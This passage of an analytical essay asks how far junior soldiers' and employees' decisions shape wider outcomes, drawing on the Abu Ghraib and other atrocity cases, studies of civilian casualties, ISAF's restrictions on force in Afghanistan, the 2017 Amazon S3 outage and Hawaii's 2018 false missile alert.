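The public could read about the abuse months before it became a scandal. Feltey notes that an Associated Press report in November 2003 attracted little interest. In January 2004 Specialist Joseph Darby, a member of Graner's company, gave criminal investigators a compact disc of photographs, and Central Command issued a press release about the abuses that month. The photographs stayed inside the criminal investigation. As a result, the panel found, the Pentagon's leaders were not ready to answer Congress or the public when the press released copies in April. CBS News' *Iraqi POW Abuse Report Excerpts* dates the start of the scandal to the broadcast of the pictures on *60 Minutes II*.

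Foreign leaders and the United Nations condemned the United States. The Vatican's foreign minister called the affair a worse blow to the country than the attacks of 11 September 2001. Feltey writes that Iraqis trusted American troops less afterwards, which made it harder for soldiers to operate among them. Rumsfeld appointed Schlesinger's panel two weeks after the broadcast. By August 2004 a major general was running detention in Iraq and reporting directly to the top commander there.

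The panel described damage to US policy, the country's image and military morale. Neither Feltey nor the panel tried to measure this damage, and it would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that was turning Iraqis against the occupation. The timing helps to explain how the affair grew so large. People could read about the guards' acts in November, but they did not see photographs of them until April. Graner would probably have had far less influence on world politics if he and his colleagues had not taken photographs.

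### Feltey's four cases

Feltey used Abu Ghraib and three other notorious crimes to test whether junior soldiers can change the outcome of a war. The earliest was the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam on 16 March 1968, when American infantry murdered nearly 500 unarmed villagers. Their captain had told them there were no civilians in the hamlet and ordered them to burn the houses. Officers up to the division's commanders helped hide the killings until a whistle-blower wrote to Congress a year later. American forces stayed in Vietnam until 1973, and Feltey argues that the war was already unpopular and that the massacre did not substantially change how they fought it.

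In March 2006 four American soldiers who had been drinking at a checkpoint near Mahmudiyah, south of Baghdad, went to a nearby house, where they raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and three members of her family. (Feltey dates this to 2005, but the news reports he cites date it to 2006.) Insurgents later killed three American soldiers in revenge. Iraq's prime minister threatened to reconsider the agreement under which the United States kept criminal jurisdiction over its own troops. This was the closest thing to a strategic effect that Feltey could find.

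Staff Sergeant Robert Bales committed the last of the four crimes on 11 March 2012, when he left his base in Afghanistan's Panjwai district and murdered sixteen people, nine of them children. Negotiations on a US-Afghan pact stopped while Afghan lawmakers demanded that Bales be tried in Afghanistan. President Hamid Karzai pressed NATO to withdraw from the villages. But on 1 May he and President Obama signed a partnership agreement, and NATO troops remained in small village outposts until late 2013.

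Feltey's claim that the strategic corporal is a myth rests on My Lai, Mahmudiyah, Panjwai and Abu Ghraib. The first three support it well as far as the outcome of each war goes. Abu Ghraib is harder to reconcile with it. In his chapter on the prison, Feltey calls the abuse the proximate cause of "most likely irreversible damage" to American strategy in Iraq and the Middle East, but three chapters later he writes that none of the four cases had significant strategic results.

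He reconciles the two statements by arguing that the guards had misunderstood guidance from above and that the people who wrote it did the strategic harm. He also reads the Schlesinger report as revealing that the US government officially condoned torture, which is hard to fit with the panel's finding that no approved procedure allowed the abuse. Even if policy was a necessary part of the cause, the guards were too. American interrogators had used harsher techniques elsewhere before the guards took their pictures, without provoking anything like the outcry of April 2004. Franklin Annis, in his Modern War Institute article, treats Abu Ghraib as the only one of the four cases that had a significant strategic impact, and Feltey's own chapter on it supports Annis.

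### A test that few decisions could pass

Feltey counts a case in favour of the strategic corporal only if it shows a "clear linkage" between a junior act and "immediate, irrevocable strategic consequences". Few decisions by presidents or ministers would pass a test this strict, and Feltey never applies it to the policy errors that he thinks decide wars. Rumsfeld's approval of harsher interrogation techniques in December 2002 would fail, because he revoked most of it within six weeks, yet Feltey blames policies of this kind for the damage at Abu Ghraib.

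If any change in a government's policy counts as a strategic effect, the suspended talks after Panjwai are a borderline case. Two governments stopped negotiating because of what one sergeant had done, but their presidents signed an agreement seven weeks later. The effect was real, though small and temporary. Feltey mentions the suspension but sets it aside, because he asks only whether an act changed a war permanently or changed nothing.

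His choice of cases also limits what he can conclude. All four are atrocities, so they cannot show what happens when a junior soldier decides well. He chose the most egregious acts he could find, presumably on the reasonable assumption that lesser ones would matter even less, but the most horrifying act does not always provoke the strongest reaction. In his chapter on Panjwai, Feltey mentions that American troops improperly disposed of Qurans from a detention centre at Parwan a few weeks before Bales's massacre. Mass protests followed across Afghanistan, and Afghan security forces killed six American servicemen. He describes the protests over the massacre as insignificant in comparison. The disposal of the Qurans, apparently a blunder, is not one of his four cases.

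Feltey accepts that tactical errors, particularly those that kill civilians, add up to heavy pressure on senior leaders. He insists that this pressure had no effect on strategy or policy. Yet his conclusion describes the orders that the commander in Afghanistan issued in 2009 to reduce civilian deaths. Four case histories cannot show the combined effect of many smaller incidents, and statistics are better suited to measuring it.

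### Attacks and tips after civilian deaths

In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) used detailed records of violence from both wars to examine whether insurgents attack more often after foreign troops kill civilians. This is hard to establish because heavy fighting produces both civilian deaths and further attacks, so the two would tend to rise and fall together even if neither caused the other.

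Condra and colleagues compared incidents by time, place and the sex of the victims, because rival explanations predict different patterns. If a killing changes what civilians tell the troops, or what the insurgents are able to do, attacks should change quickly. If insurgents use the killing as propaganda, attacks should also rise in places far away. If it drives people nearby to join the insurgency, the rise should be local and slow to appear.

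Condra and colleagues found that attacks in Afghanistan increased over months in areas where international forces had killed civilians. They found no short-run effect, and no sign that an errant air strike in one area led to more violence in others. They concluded that protecting civilians might help to reduce insurgent recruitment in Afghanistan. They found no similar reaction in Iraq, and suggested that what limits insurgent violence may differ between conflicts.

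Feltey's test would miss the Afghan effect, since a slow local rise in attacks is neither immediate nor irrevocable, though it could still get soldiers killed. But the study also weakens the popular fear of the strategic corporal, that news of a single act will inflame a whole country. Condra and colleagues found no such spread after ordinary civilian deaths in Afghanistan. Abu Ghraib may have been different, but their study does not settle that because it examined civilian casualties, not photographs of humiliated prisoners.

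*The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) found that tips to coalition forces in Iraq fell after government forces inadvertently killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. The published version covers sixty weeks from June 2007 to July 2008, in the thirteen provinces with substantial violence. Shaver and Shapiro matched newly declassified records of tips to military records of combat and to counts of civilian deaths that Iraq Body Count, an independent project, had compiled from press reports.

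In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues found part of the same pattern in Afghanistan, where civilians gave the security forces more intelligence in response to abuse by insurgents. To better judge whether the abuse caused the informing, they used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that changes how much harm civilians suffer but should not influence informing in any other way. If informing varies with that factor, harm to civilians is probably the reason.

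Jacob Shapiro, who worked on all these studies, had already stated a general conclusion in the title of *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Shapiro 2014), which noted that American commanders had struggled for years over how much risk their troops should accept to protect civilians. The title makes a stronger claim than the 2010 finding on Iraq, where civilian deaths did not lead to the rise in attacks seen in Afghanistan. The two are compatible if Iraqis punished the coalition mainly by giving it less information.

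These studies do not show how far a corporal can influence a war. They group deaths by the side that caused them, so they cannot separate a corporal's decision from a pilot's or a general's. They measure attacks and tips, but nobody has worked out how many extra attacks or lost tips would change a campaign's outcome. Press reports also miss some deaths, especially where reporters cannot go. The researchers knew of no data on tips that Iraqis gave to insurgents, so they could not tell whether people who stopped helping the coalition began helping the insurgents.

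### Crimes, mistakes and authorized decisions

Officers have used "strategic corporal" for soldiers who did very different things. Some committed crimes, acts they knew or should have known were against the law or their orders. Others made mistakes, getting the facts or the execution wrong while trying to do their job properly. Krulak's Hernandez, by contrast, made a good-faith decision within his delegated authority, based on what he knew. Such a decision can turn out badly even if a careful superior would have made the same one.

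| Evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Photographed abuse at Abu Ghraib | Crime |
| Guards taking clothes and bedding at interrogators' request | Unclear, because the guards did not know what the rules allowed |
| My Lai | Crime, partly on a captain's orders |
| Mahmudiyah and Panjwai | Crime, with no claim of authority |
| Disposal of Qurans at Parwan | Apparently a mistake |
| Attacks after civilian deaths (Condra and colleagues) | Killings by international forces, whatever the reason |
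| Tips after civilian deaths (Shaver and Shapiro) | Inadvertent killings by government forces, which could be mistakes or authorized decisions |

Feltey's four cases are therefore evidence about crimes, and they are of little use to an employer deciding how much to delegate to an honest subordinate. The statistical studies are more relevant, but they do not distinguish a soldier who misread a situation from one who followed his rules correctly and still killed a bystander.

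Most mistakes by junior soldiers probably have only local effects. In June 2003, during a riot at Camp Cropper, another American prison in Iraq, a guard took off his uniform top and flexed his muscles at the prisoners. The riot got worse, and guards opened fire and wounded five people. Taguba recorded the incident among many others, and it caused no crisis comparable to Abu Ghraib.

Taguba also named some junior people who had acted well. William Kimbro, a Navy dog handler, refused to take part in improper interrogations despite heavy pressure from intelligence staff. Lieutenant David Sutton stopped an abuse and reported it, and Darby handed over his evidence. Specialist Jason Kennel, another guard, said that intelligence staff would tell guards to take away prisoners' mattresses, sheets and clothes. He thought they needed to give him paperwork if they wanted him to do that. He later learned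 that guards were not allowed to do anything to embarrass prisoners. Asking for a written order is a useful habit for a junior person whose authority is unclear, because it takes little effort and makes someone else state what he is authorizing.

Commanders who feared the strategic corporal tended to move decisions up the chain of command. That may prevent some mistakes, but it does little to stop crimes. Bales did not ask anyone for permission, so a stricter approval procedure would not have stopped him. More approvals can also delay legitimate decisions. On 24 November 2003, staff at Abu Ghraib learned that a prisoner in the cellblock where most of the abuse took place had a pistol, which an Iraqi guard had smuggled in. A hastily formed team went to search his cell, and both the prisoner and a military policeman suffered gunshot wounds. The investigating colonel listed the many levels of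 authorization needed for lethal force among the contributing factors. Despite these controls on lethal force, hardly anyone was checking how guards in that cellblock treated unarmed prisoners.

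## Afghanistan: restricting when soldiers may use force

In May 2009 aircraft supporting coalition and Afghan troops in a firefight killed many civilians in Farah province, western Afghanistan. Such deaths had become a serious political problem for the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force fighting the Taliban alongside the Afghan government. UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, counted 2,118 civilian deaths in 2008 and attributed 828 of them (39%) to international and Afghan government forces. Most of the soldiers and pilots responsible were presumably trying to hit an enemy, or someone they took for one, rather than committing crimes like those at Abu Ghraib, so ISAF's commanders could hope to save lives by changing the orders they gave.

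### McChrystal's directive

General Stanley McChrystal, who had just taken command of ISAF, issued a tactical directive on 2 July 2009. A tactical directive is a commander's standing guidance on using force, and troops follow it in addition to their rules of engagement. His predecessor had issued one the previous September, but McChrystal's was clearer about air strikes and house searches. *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints the parts that McChrystal made public.

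He argued that ISAF could win its battles and still lose the war if it alienated the population. He therefore allowed air strikes, artillery and mortar fire on residential compounds only under a few conditions, which he kept secret. Afghan forces were to carry out any entry into an Afghan house, and ISAF troops could enter or fire on a mosque only in self-defence. According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), the goal was to reserve close air support (aircraft helping troops in a ground fight) for forces in imminent danger of being overrun. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) gives the example of Taliban fighters who take cover in a compound, in which case ISAF troops could break off the fight and wait them out instead of calling for aircraft.

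These limits applied mainly to the commanders who approved heavy weapons. The rules of engagement still governed a soldier's use of his own rifle. But the limits also affected junior leaders, because radios had given them access to heavy weapons. Singer (2009), in *Tactical Generals*, observed that a 20-year-old corporal could now call in air strikes that a 40-year-old colonel would once have directed. McChrystal took back the part of that power with the most irreversible effects. A squad that waits an hour can usually still attack, unless the fighters have escaped, but nobody can undo the bombing of a house.

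For everything else he relied on mission command. He wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation, and he expected even the most junior soldiers to understand his intent and act on it. Officers called this "courageous restraint", which meant holding fire when the law allowed a shot and accepting some extra danger to spare civilians.

McChrystal kept an exception for self-defence, which let commanders protect the lives of their troops when they had no other way to counter the threat. The exception was narrow because a squad under fire from a house can often do something else, such as withdraw. In the released text, McChrystal did not specify who decides that no other option remains. The squad leader knows best how bad his position is, but the officer who controls the aircraft has to be convinced of it over the radio.

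### Extra limits from lower headquarters

General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010 and reviewed the directives. In a later article with Christopher Kolenda, which the ICRC also reprints, he wrote that the directives were generally sound but that some commanders below him had been adding their own restrictions. Some troops had also become too cautious. APA's *Petraeus clarifies rules on Afghan air strikes*, which carries a Reuters report, mentions concerns that they had avoided calling for air power even when it was appropriate.

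A brigade commander had good reasons to be stricter than his orders required. He could expect an investigation if he approved a strike that killed a family, but his superiors might never hear about a strike he refused, even if the Taliban got away. When commanders at several successive levels reason this way, they produce the cascade of restrictions that Franklin Annis described, and a sergeant may end up with far less freedom than the general at the top intended.

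Petraeus tried to stop subordinate commanders from adding their own restrictions. His directive of 1 August 2010 required them to get his approval before restricting the guidance further. ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus issues updated Tactical Directive, Emphasizes ‘Disciplined Use of Force’* gives the unclassified text. Before approving any air strike or artillery fire, a commander had to determine that no civilians were present. If he could not assess the risk, he could approve it only under two conditions that concerned danger to ISAF and Afghan troops. Petraeus repeated the exception for self-defence, told commanders to reinforce it and asked troops to use their "best judgment according to the situation on the ground".

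Petraeus wrote afterwards that the change went well, but Feltey describes battalion commanders who needed a general's permission for anything larger than a platoon operation, which suggests that the habit of adding approvals was hard to break. A ban on stricter rules also cannot stop a captain from making it known, without writing anything down, that he dislikes requests for aircraft.

The UN had the opposite worry, and in *Parties to Afghan conflict should escalate protection of civilians in 2011* (2011), UNAMA asked the international forces to ensure that regional commanders fully implemented the directives, with standard monitoring. Both complaints could be true, since ISAF had troops from dozens of countries and some commanders may have tightened rules that others neglected.

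### A car approaching a checkpoint

The directives on air strikes were little help to a soldier at a roadblock with a car coming towards him. ISAF covered this case in separate procedures on escalation of force, a sequence of steps that starts with signals and may end with lethal fire. It issued the procedures in February 2010 and updated them in April. By then, shootings at checkpoints and by convoys had risen steeply. American officials described these shootings as the leading cause of civilian deaths and injuries at the hands of Western forces, according to the New York Times' *Shootings of Afghans on rise at checkpoints*.

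Suppose a car comes round a bend 200 metres from a checkpoint at 50 kilometres an hour. If it does not slow down, it will reach the soldiers in about fourteen seconds.

A soldier first signals to the driver, perhaps with a raised hand, a flag or a bright light. At this distance he can see the type of car and roughly how fast it is going, but probably not the driver's face. If the car brakes, he can be fairly confident that the driver means no harm. If it keeps coming, he learns much less, because the driver may be a suicide bomber but may also be looking at his children in the back seat, have the sun in his eyes or not understand the signal.

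About seven seconds later, the car is 100 metres away and the soldier fires a warning shot into the ground beside the road. An inattentive driver will now realize that something is wrong. But he may not know who is shooting or at whom, and if he is frightened he may speed up to get away. The soldier cannot tell this from an attack. He also has less time to watch what the driver does next, because the car kept approaching while he aimed.

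At 50 metres he has three or four seconds left. He can shoot at the engine or tyres, which may not stop the car in time, or at the driver. He still does not know why the driver has not stopped for the signal or the warning shot. He may kill a family if he shoots, but if he holds his fire and the car contains a bomb, he and his squad may die. Bombers did attack such positions. In June 2010 one struck a checkpoint that Afghan police and international troops shared in Kunar province, killing a civilian and injuring thirteen.

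No superior could answer a request in those fourteen seconds, so any control over the decision has to come beforehand. *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016), a report by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic on how soldiers judge hostile intent, lists "excessive subjectivity" among the shortcomings of the American rule. A tighter definition of hostile intent might help, but much of the subjectivity comes from how little the soldier can find out.

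The signals are useful only if innocent drivers respond to them differently from bombers, and to do that innocent drivers must know what the signals mean. The most promising parts of ISAF's approach therefore focused on the drivers. UNAMA's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2010* describes procedures under which troops were to consult local Afghan leaders and adapt their methods to the area. After troops fired on a bus in Kandahar province on 12 April, killing five civilians and injuring eighteen, ISAF promised more non-lethal equipment and a larger campaign to explain the signals to the public. UNAMA could not confirm that ISAF delivered either.

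UNAMA recorded 15 such incidents in January and February 2010 and 32 in the remaining ten months, so the monthly rate fell by 57% after the first procedures came out. These figures add up to 47, but UNAMA gives 54 for the whole year. Troops still killed 45 civilians in this way in 2010, 15% more than in 2009. The deadliest month was April, after ISAF had issued the procedures. UNAMA did not count the drivers who stopped in time or report how many bombers the soldiers shot, so nobody can calculate from its figures how often a soldier who fired was right.

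A few of these shootings had wider political effects. Large crowds demonstrated after troops killed an imam in Kabul in January, a doctor in Wardak province in March, and a woman and child in Kabul in May. The doctor had left his house and was reportedly standing too close to a convoy.

### Civilian deaths before and after

UNAMA's yearly counts show that international and Afghan government forces killed far fewer civilians after 2008, while the total number of civilian deaths rose.

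| Year | All civilian deaths | Deaths attributed to international and Afghan government forces | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,118 | 828 | 39% |
| 2009 | 2,412 | 596 | 25% |
| 2010 | 2,777 | 440 | 16% |
| 2011 | 3,021 | 410 | 14% |

Security incidents rose from 11,524 in 2009 to 19,403 in 2010 and 22,903 in 2011, according to figures cited in UNAMA's *Afghanistan Annual Report 2011* (2012). International and government forces killed half as many civilians in 2011 as in 2008, even though the number of incidents had nearly doubled since 2009.

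The best evidence that the directives helped is that the fall in civilian deaths came from air attacks, which McChrystal had restricted most tightly. Air attacks killed 359 civilians in 2009, according to UNAMA's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009*, and 171 in 2010. That drop of 188 is larger than the total fall in deaths attributed to these forces, which was 156, because deaths from all their other methods combined rose slightly. This is roughly what one would expect if commanders were obeying McChrystal.

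The directives cannot fully explain the changes in deaths. McChrystal issued his halfway through 2009, yet deaths for the whole year were 28% lower than in 2008. UNAMA credited the new commander and clearer command structures as well as the directive. In 2010 the United States sent many more troops, special forces carried out more raids, and ISAF issued new orders on night raids and required its units to operate with Afghan partners. In 2011 much of the fighting moved from the south to the east and south-east. General John Allen, the next commander, revised the directive again that November (ISAF, 2011).

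Civilian deaths from air strikes also rose again during 2010, from 69 in the first half of the year to 102 in the second. Most of the second half came after Petraeus's directive. UNAMA linked the rise to much heavier use of aircraft. Petraeus's written test for each strike was strict, but if commanders approve many more strikes, they will make a few more mistakes even when they judge each strike as carefully as before.

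The counts have limits too. UNAMA often could not tell which force was responsible, so its figures include deaths caused by Afghan units, which ISAF's directive covered only when they were working with ISAF. It left out victims whose civilian status was uncertain, and it acknowledged that it might be missing deaths, particularly in night raids. ISAF disputed some cases, including two sets of air strikes in Helmand in October 2010 that UNAMA believed had killed at least twenty civilians. These problems could shift the yearly figures, but they are unlikely to explain a fall of half.

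### The risk to the troops

Many soldiers thought the rules behind the reduction put them in more danger. RFE/RL reported their frustration that they could not call in air strikes on buildings where they suspected the Taliban were hiding, or fire on militant positions until someone there had fired on them. Critics in Congress said that the restrictions, real or perceived, put American forces at unnecessary risk.

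McChrystal had accepted from the start that restraint involved risk to his troops, but he argued that excessive force would create far greater risks by alienating the people. This has some support from Condra and colleagues, who found that attacks in an area rose in the months after international forces killed civilians there. McChrystal could reasonably weigh the immediate danger against the later benefit across a whole campaign, but that would be little comfort to a sergeant under fire, because the soldiers who take the risk may not be the ones who benefit. A squad that lets gunmen escape from a compound is in more danger that afternoon, and its replacement may be the unit that faces fewer attacks in the spring as a result.

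The only figures that bear directly on the dispute come from Petraeus and Kolenda, who report that between 2010 and 2012 civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41% and American losses in ground engagements fell by 22%. If that is right, protecting civilians was at least compatible with protecting soldiers. But Petraeus was defending his own policy, and the comparison starts a year after McChrystal's directive, so it cannot show whether that directive led to more soldiers' deaths. A Washington Post report in the same ICRC case attributes part of the 2012 fall in civilian deaths to a decline in ground fighting, which would have reduced American losses under almost any rules.

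Settling the matter would require reviewing the occasions when troops asked for a strike and did not get one, and working out what would have happened if they had. Neither the complaints nor Petraeus's figures provide this comparison. Petraeus did concede part of the soldiers' case when he banned extra restrictions. He wrote that these additions had hampered commanders' ability to do all that was necessary to protect their troops, though he blamed officers below him and not McChrystal.

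### The tactical general

A general can control junior decisions in advance with a directive, or as they happen by using live video and radio. Peter W. Singer, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an officer who does the latter a "tactical general", the reverse of Krulak's strategic corporal. Singer's article came out five days after McChrystal signed his directive.

Singer opens with a four-star general who proudly described a strike to him. The general had spent two hours watching video from a Predator drone, and saw two insurgent leaders slip into a compound and other men come and go with weapons. Once he was sure of the target, he ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb himself.

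A general has good reasons to do this. He knows his own intent better than anyone else, and he will have to answer for any dead civilians, as Karl Eikenberry thought senior commanders should. He can also adjust the plan as soon as he notices that the situation has changed. In this case he had two hours to decide whether to strike a compound, far longer than anyone had at the checkpoint. When waiting does little harm and a mistake would kill a household, it makes sense to have a senior officer review the decision.

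But even after two hours of video, this general did not know whether the compound was empty. He reasoned that any civilians inside had to know that fighters were using it. That reasoning would not have met the test Petraeus set in 2010. Video also misled commanders during Operation Anaconda, a battle in eastern Afghanistan in 2002. They watched al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan called for Americans to be there. An officer in the division that fought the battle told a reporter that commanders focused on what the drone showed and neglected what was happening elsewhere.

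General Tommy Franks made a similar mistake during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. His electronic map showed no Iraqi units near several of his own, so he concluded that his troops there were idle and berated the commander of his land forces. They were in fact fighting one of the hardest battles of the invasion, against groups of irregulars too small to appear on the map.

Distant control also takes up time. One Air Force officer told Singer that information that could have saved lives "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours". During Anaconda, staff officers in the United States called the headquarters in Afghanistan for details to put in their generals' morning briefings. A Marine officer elsewhere in Afghanistan received orders from three senior commanders. The first told him to seize a town 50 miles away, the second to take only the road outside it, and the third to only patrol within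 five miles of his base. He took the town. When a general directs a platoon, his own strategic work goes undone because the captain he displaces cannot do it for him.

The longest-lasting damage may be to junior officers. A former Predator squadron commander worried that a lieutenant would learn that the people watching the screens are always smarter, and would become a general without having decided much himself. This would undo the preparation Krulak wanted.

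Singer relies on well-known stories and interviews, many of them anonymous, so he cannot show how common the problem was. But eight years later, Breaking Defense (2017) reported that General Mark Milley, the Army's chief of staff, said its leaders micromanaged subordinates "all the time". Defense One (2017) doubted that he could change this, because every improvement in communications since the telegraph has encouraged commanders to centralize. An enemy may force the change. CEPA, a think tank, warns that radio and network traffic reveals where command posts are, so generals who direct every engagement by video are likely to be found and killed.

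The Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University argues instead that exaggerated fear of micromanagement made senior leaders reluctant to impose successful tactics on brigade commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan, so good methods failed to spread. This is a fair criticism of generals who leave everything to their subordinates, but it doesn't justify telling a captain where to put each of his men. A general can require every brigade to use a method that has worked elsewhere without watching its patrols on a screen, as Petraeus did when he required every commander to keep to the same limits on force.

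## Two mistaken commands: Amazon's storage outage and Hawaii's missile alert

ISAF's commanders tried to control their subordinates with written orders and sometimes with live video. An employer whose staff work through computers can also build limits into their tools, so that a wrong command does less harm or never takes effect. Amazon and the state of Hawaii each added such limits after one employee disrupted a huge number of people's day. Amazon's employee made a typing mistake, while Hawaii's apparently sent the alert on purpose because he believed that a missile was on its way.

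### A mistyped input at Amazon

Amazon Web Services rents computing power and storage to other businesses. Its Simple Storage Service, or S3, holds files for thousands of websites and apps. On the morning of 28 February 2017, engineers were trying to find out why the S3 billing system in Northern Virginia was running slowly. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* gives the fullest account of what followed.

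At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an authorized member of the S3 team entered a command meant to take a small number of servers out of service. The employee was following an established written procedure but got one of the inputs wrong, so the command removed many more servers than intended.

Some of those servers supported two other parts of S3. One was the index, which records where every stored object in the region is. S3 cannot fetch, list, store or delete anything without it. The other was the placement system, which finds space for new objects and depends on the index. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not handle requests while they restarted. Customers also had trouble with other services that relied on S3, including the one that starts new virtual servers.

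Amazon had designed S3 to survive the loss of many servers. But nobody had fully restarted either system in the company's larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since then. The restart and the safety checks took longer than the engineers expected. Customers could begin to retrieve files at 12:26 p.m., almost three hours after the command, and S3 was back to normal at 1:54. The software for editing Amazon's public status page also relied on S3, so for the first two hours staff could not update the status of individual services there and posted on Twitter instead.

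CBS News' *Amazon Web Services outage causes widespread internet problems* reported that the outage affected thousands of websites and apps. King's (2017) *Here’s Why Amazon’s Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* named the workplace tools Slack and Trello among them, and IBTimes UK named the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Amazon gave no figure for its customers' losses. Any estimate depends on guessing how much of the interrupted business was lost and how much was only delayed until later that afternoon. The outage reached very far, but it lasted just over four hours, and calling it a strategic effect would be an exaggeration.

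### A drill in Hawaii

In 2017, while North Korea was testing missiles, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began to practise warning the public of an attack. In a drill, a supervisor pretended to be calling from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch. The warning officers on duty then prepared an alert and sent a test version, which went no further than a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

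On 13 January 2018 the agency sent a live alert to the whole state. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated. One of its attorneys set out the preliminary findings minute by minute in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018).

The midnight shift supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill during the 8:00 a.m. shift change because he wanted the day shift to practise at a difficult moment. He mentioned it to the day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the officers going home. The day supervisor was therefore not in place to supervise his own staff when it began.

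At 8:05 the midnight supervisor called the three officers on duty and played a recording. It began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the script required. In between, against the agency's procedures, it contained the text of a real alert, including the sentence "This is not a drill." The officer at the alert terminal later stated in writing that he heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". He chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. When a prompt appeared with the words "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", he clicked yes. At 8:07 phones across Hawaii showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile.

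Officials at first said that someone doing a routine test had hit the live button, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *False missile alert raises questions about preparedness*. By the end of the month, MPR News (2018) reported the FCC's finding that the officer had mistaken the drill for a real emergency. Wiley said investigators could not fully judge the officer's account because he had refused to speak to them, though the officer had correctly remembered the words "This is not a drill."

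The state fired the officer and suspended one official, and two others resigned, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. State officials said the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. If so, his superiors had good reason not to leave him alone with a statewide alarm. The FCC's final report, *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. Amazon's summary does not mention punishment. Krulak wanted young Marines to have the freedom to fail, and an organization can grant that freedom much more easily if it has first limited the damage one failure can do.

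### Thirty-eight minutes

Once the alert was sent, no one who relayed it could stop it. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that the four national wireless carriers and most broadcasters had passed it on within seconds. None of them had discretion to question it. FEMA could not have caught the mistake either. Its staff told the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general that they cannot tell a mistaken alert from a true one, since only the sender knows what is happening locally (DHS OIG, *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)*, 2018).

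The agency learned of its mistake almost at once, when the alert sounded on the officer's own phone at 8:08. Its director told the governor a minute later that the alert was false. The public did not get a correction through the same alert systems until 8:45. Wiley's timeline shows what caused the delay.

| Time | What the agency was doing | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07–8:09 | Discovering the mistake and telling the governor | 2 |
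| 8:09–8:27 | Cancelling the alert, calling officials and broadcasters, posting on social media | 18 |
| 8:27–8:31 | Choosing a type of message and consulting FEMA | 4 |
| 8:31–8:45 | Writing and sending the correction | 14 |

The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which kept it from reaching phones that had been off or out of range but sent no correction to people who had already read it. The agency posted on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20 that there was no threat. Governor David Ige did not share the post until 8:24 because, as he later admitted, he did not know his Twitter password.

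Staff then met to discuss how to send a correction. They had spent months refining their drill checklist and had finished the latest version eight days earlier, but it had no step for a false alert. They called FEMA, left a message, and got through at 8:30. Everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds on the type of message to use.

The agency did not need FEMA's permission. Its officials told the inspector general that they knew this but thought it prudent to ask for advice because the first message had been so grave. Yet one of them wrote afterwards that he had sent the correction "after getting authorization from FEMA", and FEMA asked him to change the wording. Someone who has just made a terrible mistake may well want another person's agreement before using the same system again, even if he doesn't need it. But the consultation took only a few of the 38 minutes. The Hawaii Department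 of Defense's *Preparedness Report* (2018) gives the lack of a prepared response as the main cause of the delay.

Senators soon introduced a bill to make the federal government solely responsible for missile alerts. Generals in Afghanistan had similarly taken decisions away from their subordinates, although a sergeant in a firefight knows things his general does not. The case for centralizing missile alerts is stronger. Everything a warning officer in Honolulu knows about a missile comes from Pacific Command, so little local knowledge would be lost if someone closer to the radar sent the warning.

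### How people reacted

McGinnis and the inspector general both wrote of widespread panic. The Christian Science Monitor described parents huddling with their children in bathtubs and drivers leaving their cars to shelter in a tunnel. But the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that University of Delaware researchers had found far less panic than they expected.

DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, asked residents what they had done. Most had not taken shelter straight away, according to University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. They looked at news sites and social media, or watched what other people were doing, to find out whether the warning was true. Checking first is sensible if the alarm is false, but it is dangerous in a real attack because there is so little time to take shelter. Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic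 Missile False Alert* (2018) told residents to expect less than 12 to 15 minutes between a warning and impact.

Murthy, Krishna and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention read 14,530 tweets from the 38 minutes before and the 38 minutes after the correction (*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, 2019). Before the correction, people passed on the warning, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. Afterwards, many were angry, complained that they had not known how to shelter from a missile, or asked how they could trust the next alert. They did not report how common each reaction was, and their keyword search may have picked up tweets from people far from Hawaii.

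A study by Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver examined tweets from 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii, so that it could compare them with the same people's earlier tweets. UC Irvine (2019) reported that the anxiety expressed in these tweets rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes during the alert and stayed high for some people for at least two days. Some people who saw official tweets calling the alert false did not know whether to believe them. Tweets are only a rough measure of what people feel, but the findings support the FCC's advice to send a correction through the same systems that carried the mistake.

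The lasting effect on trust is less clear. Sarah DeYoung said that false alarms do not generally lead people to ignore later warnings. But her respondents expected to trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning.

### Limits on rate and reach

Amazon changed the tool its employee had used. The tool now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would leave a subsystem below the minimum capacity it needs to work.

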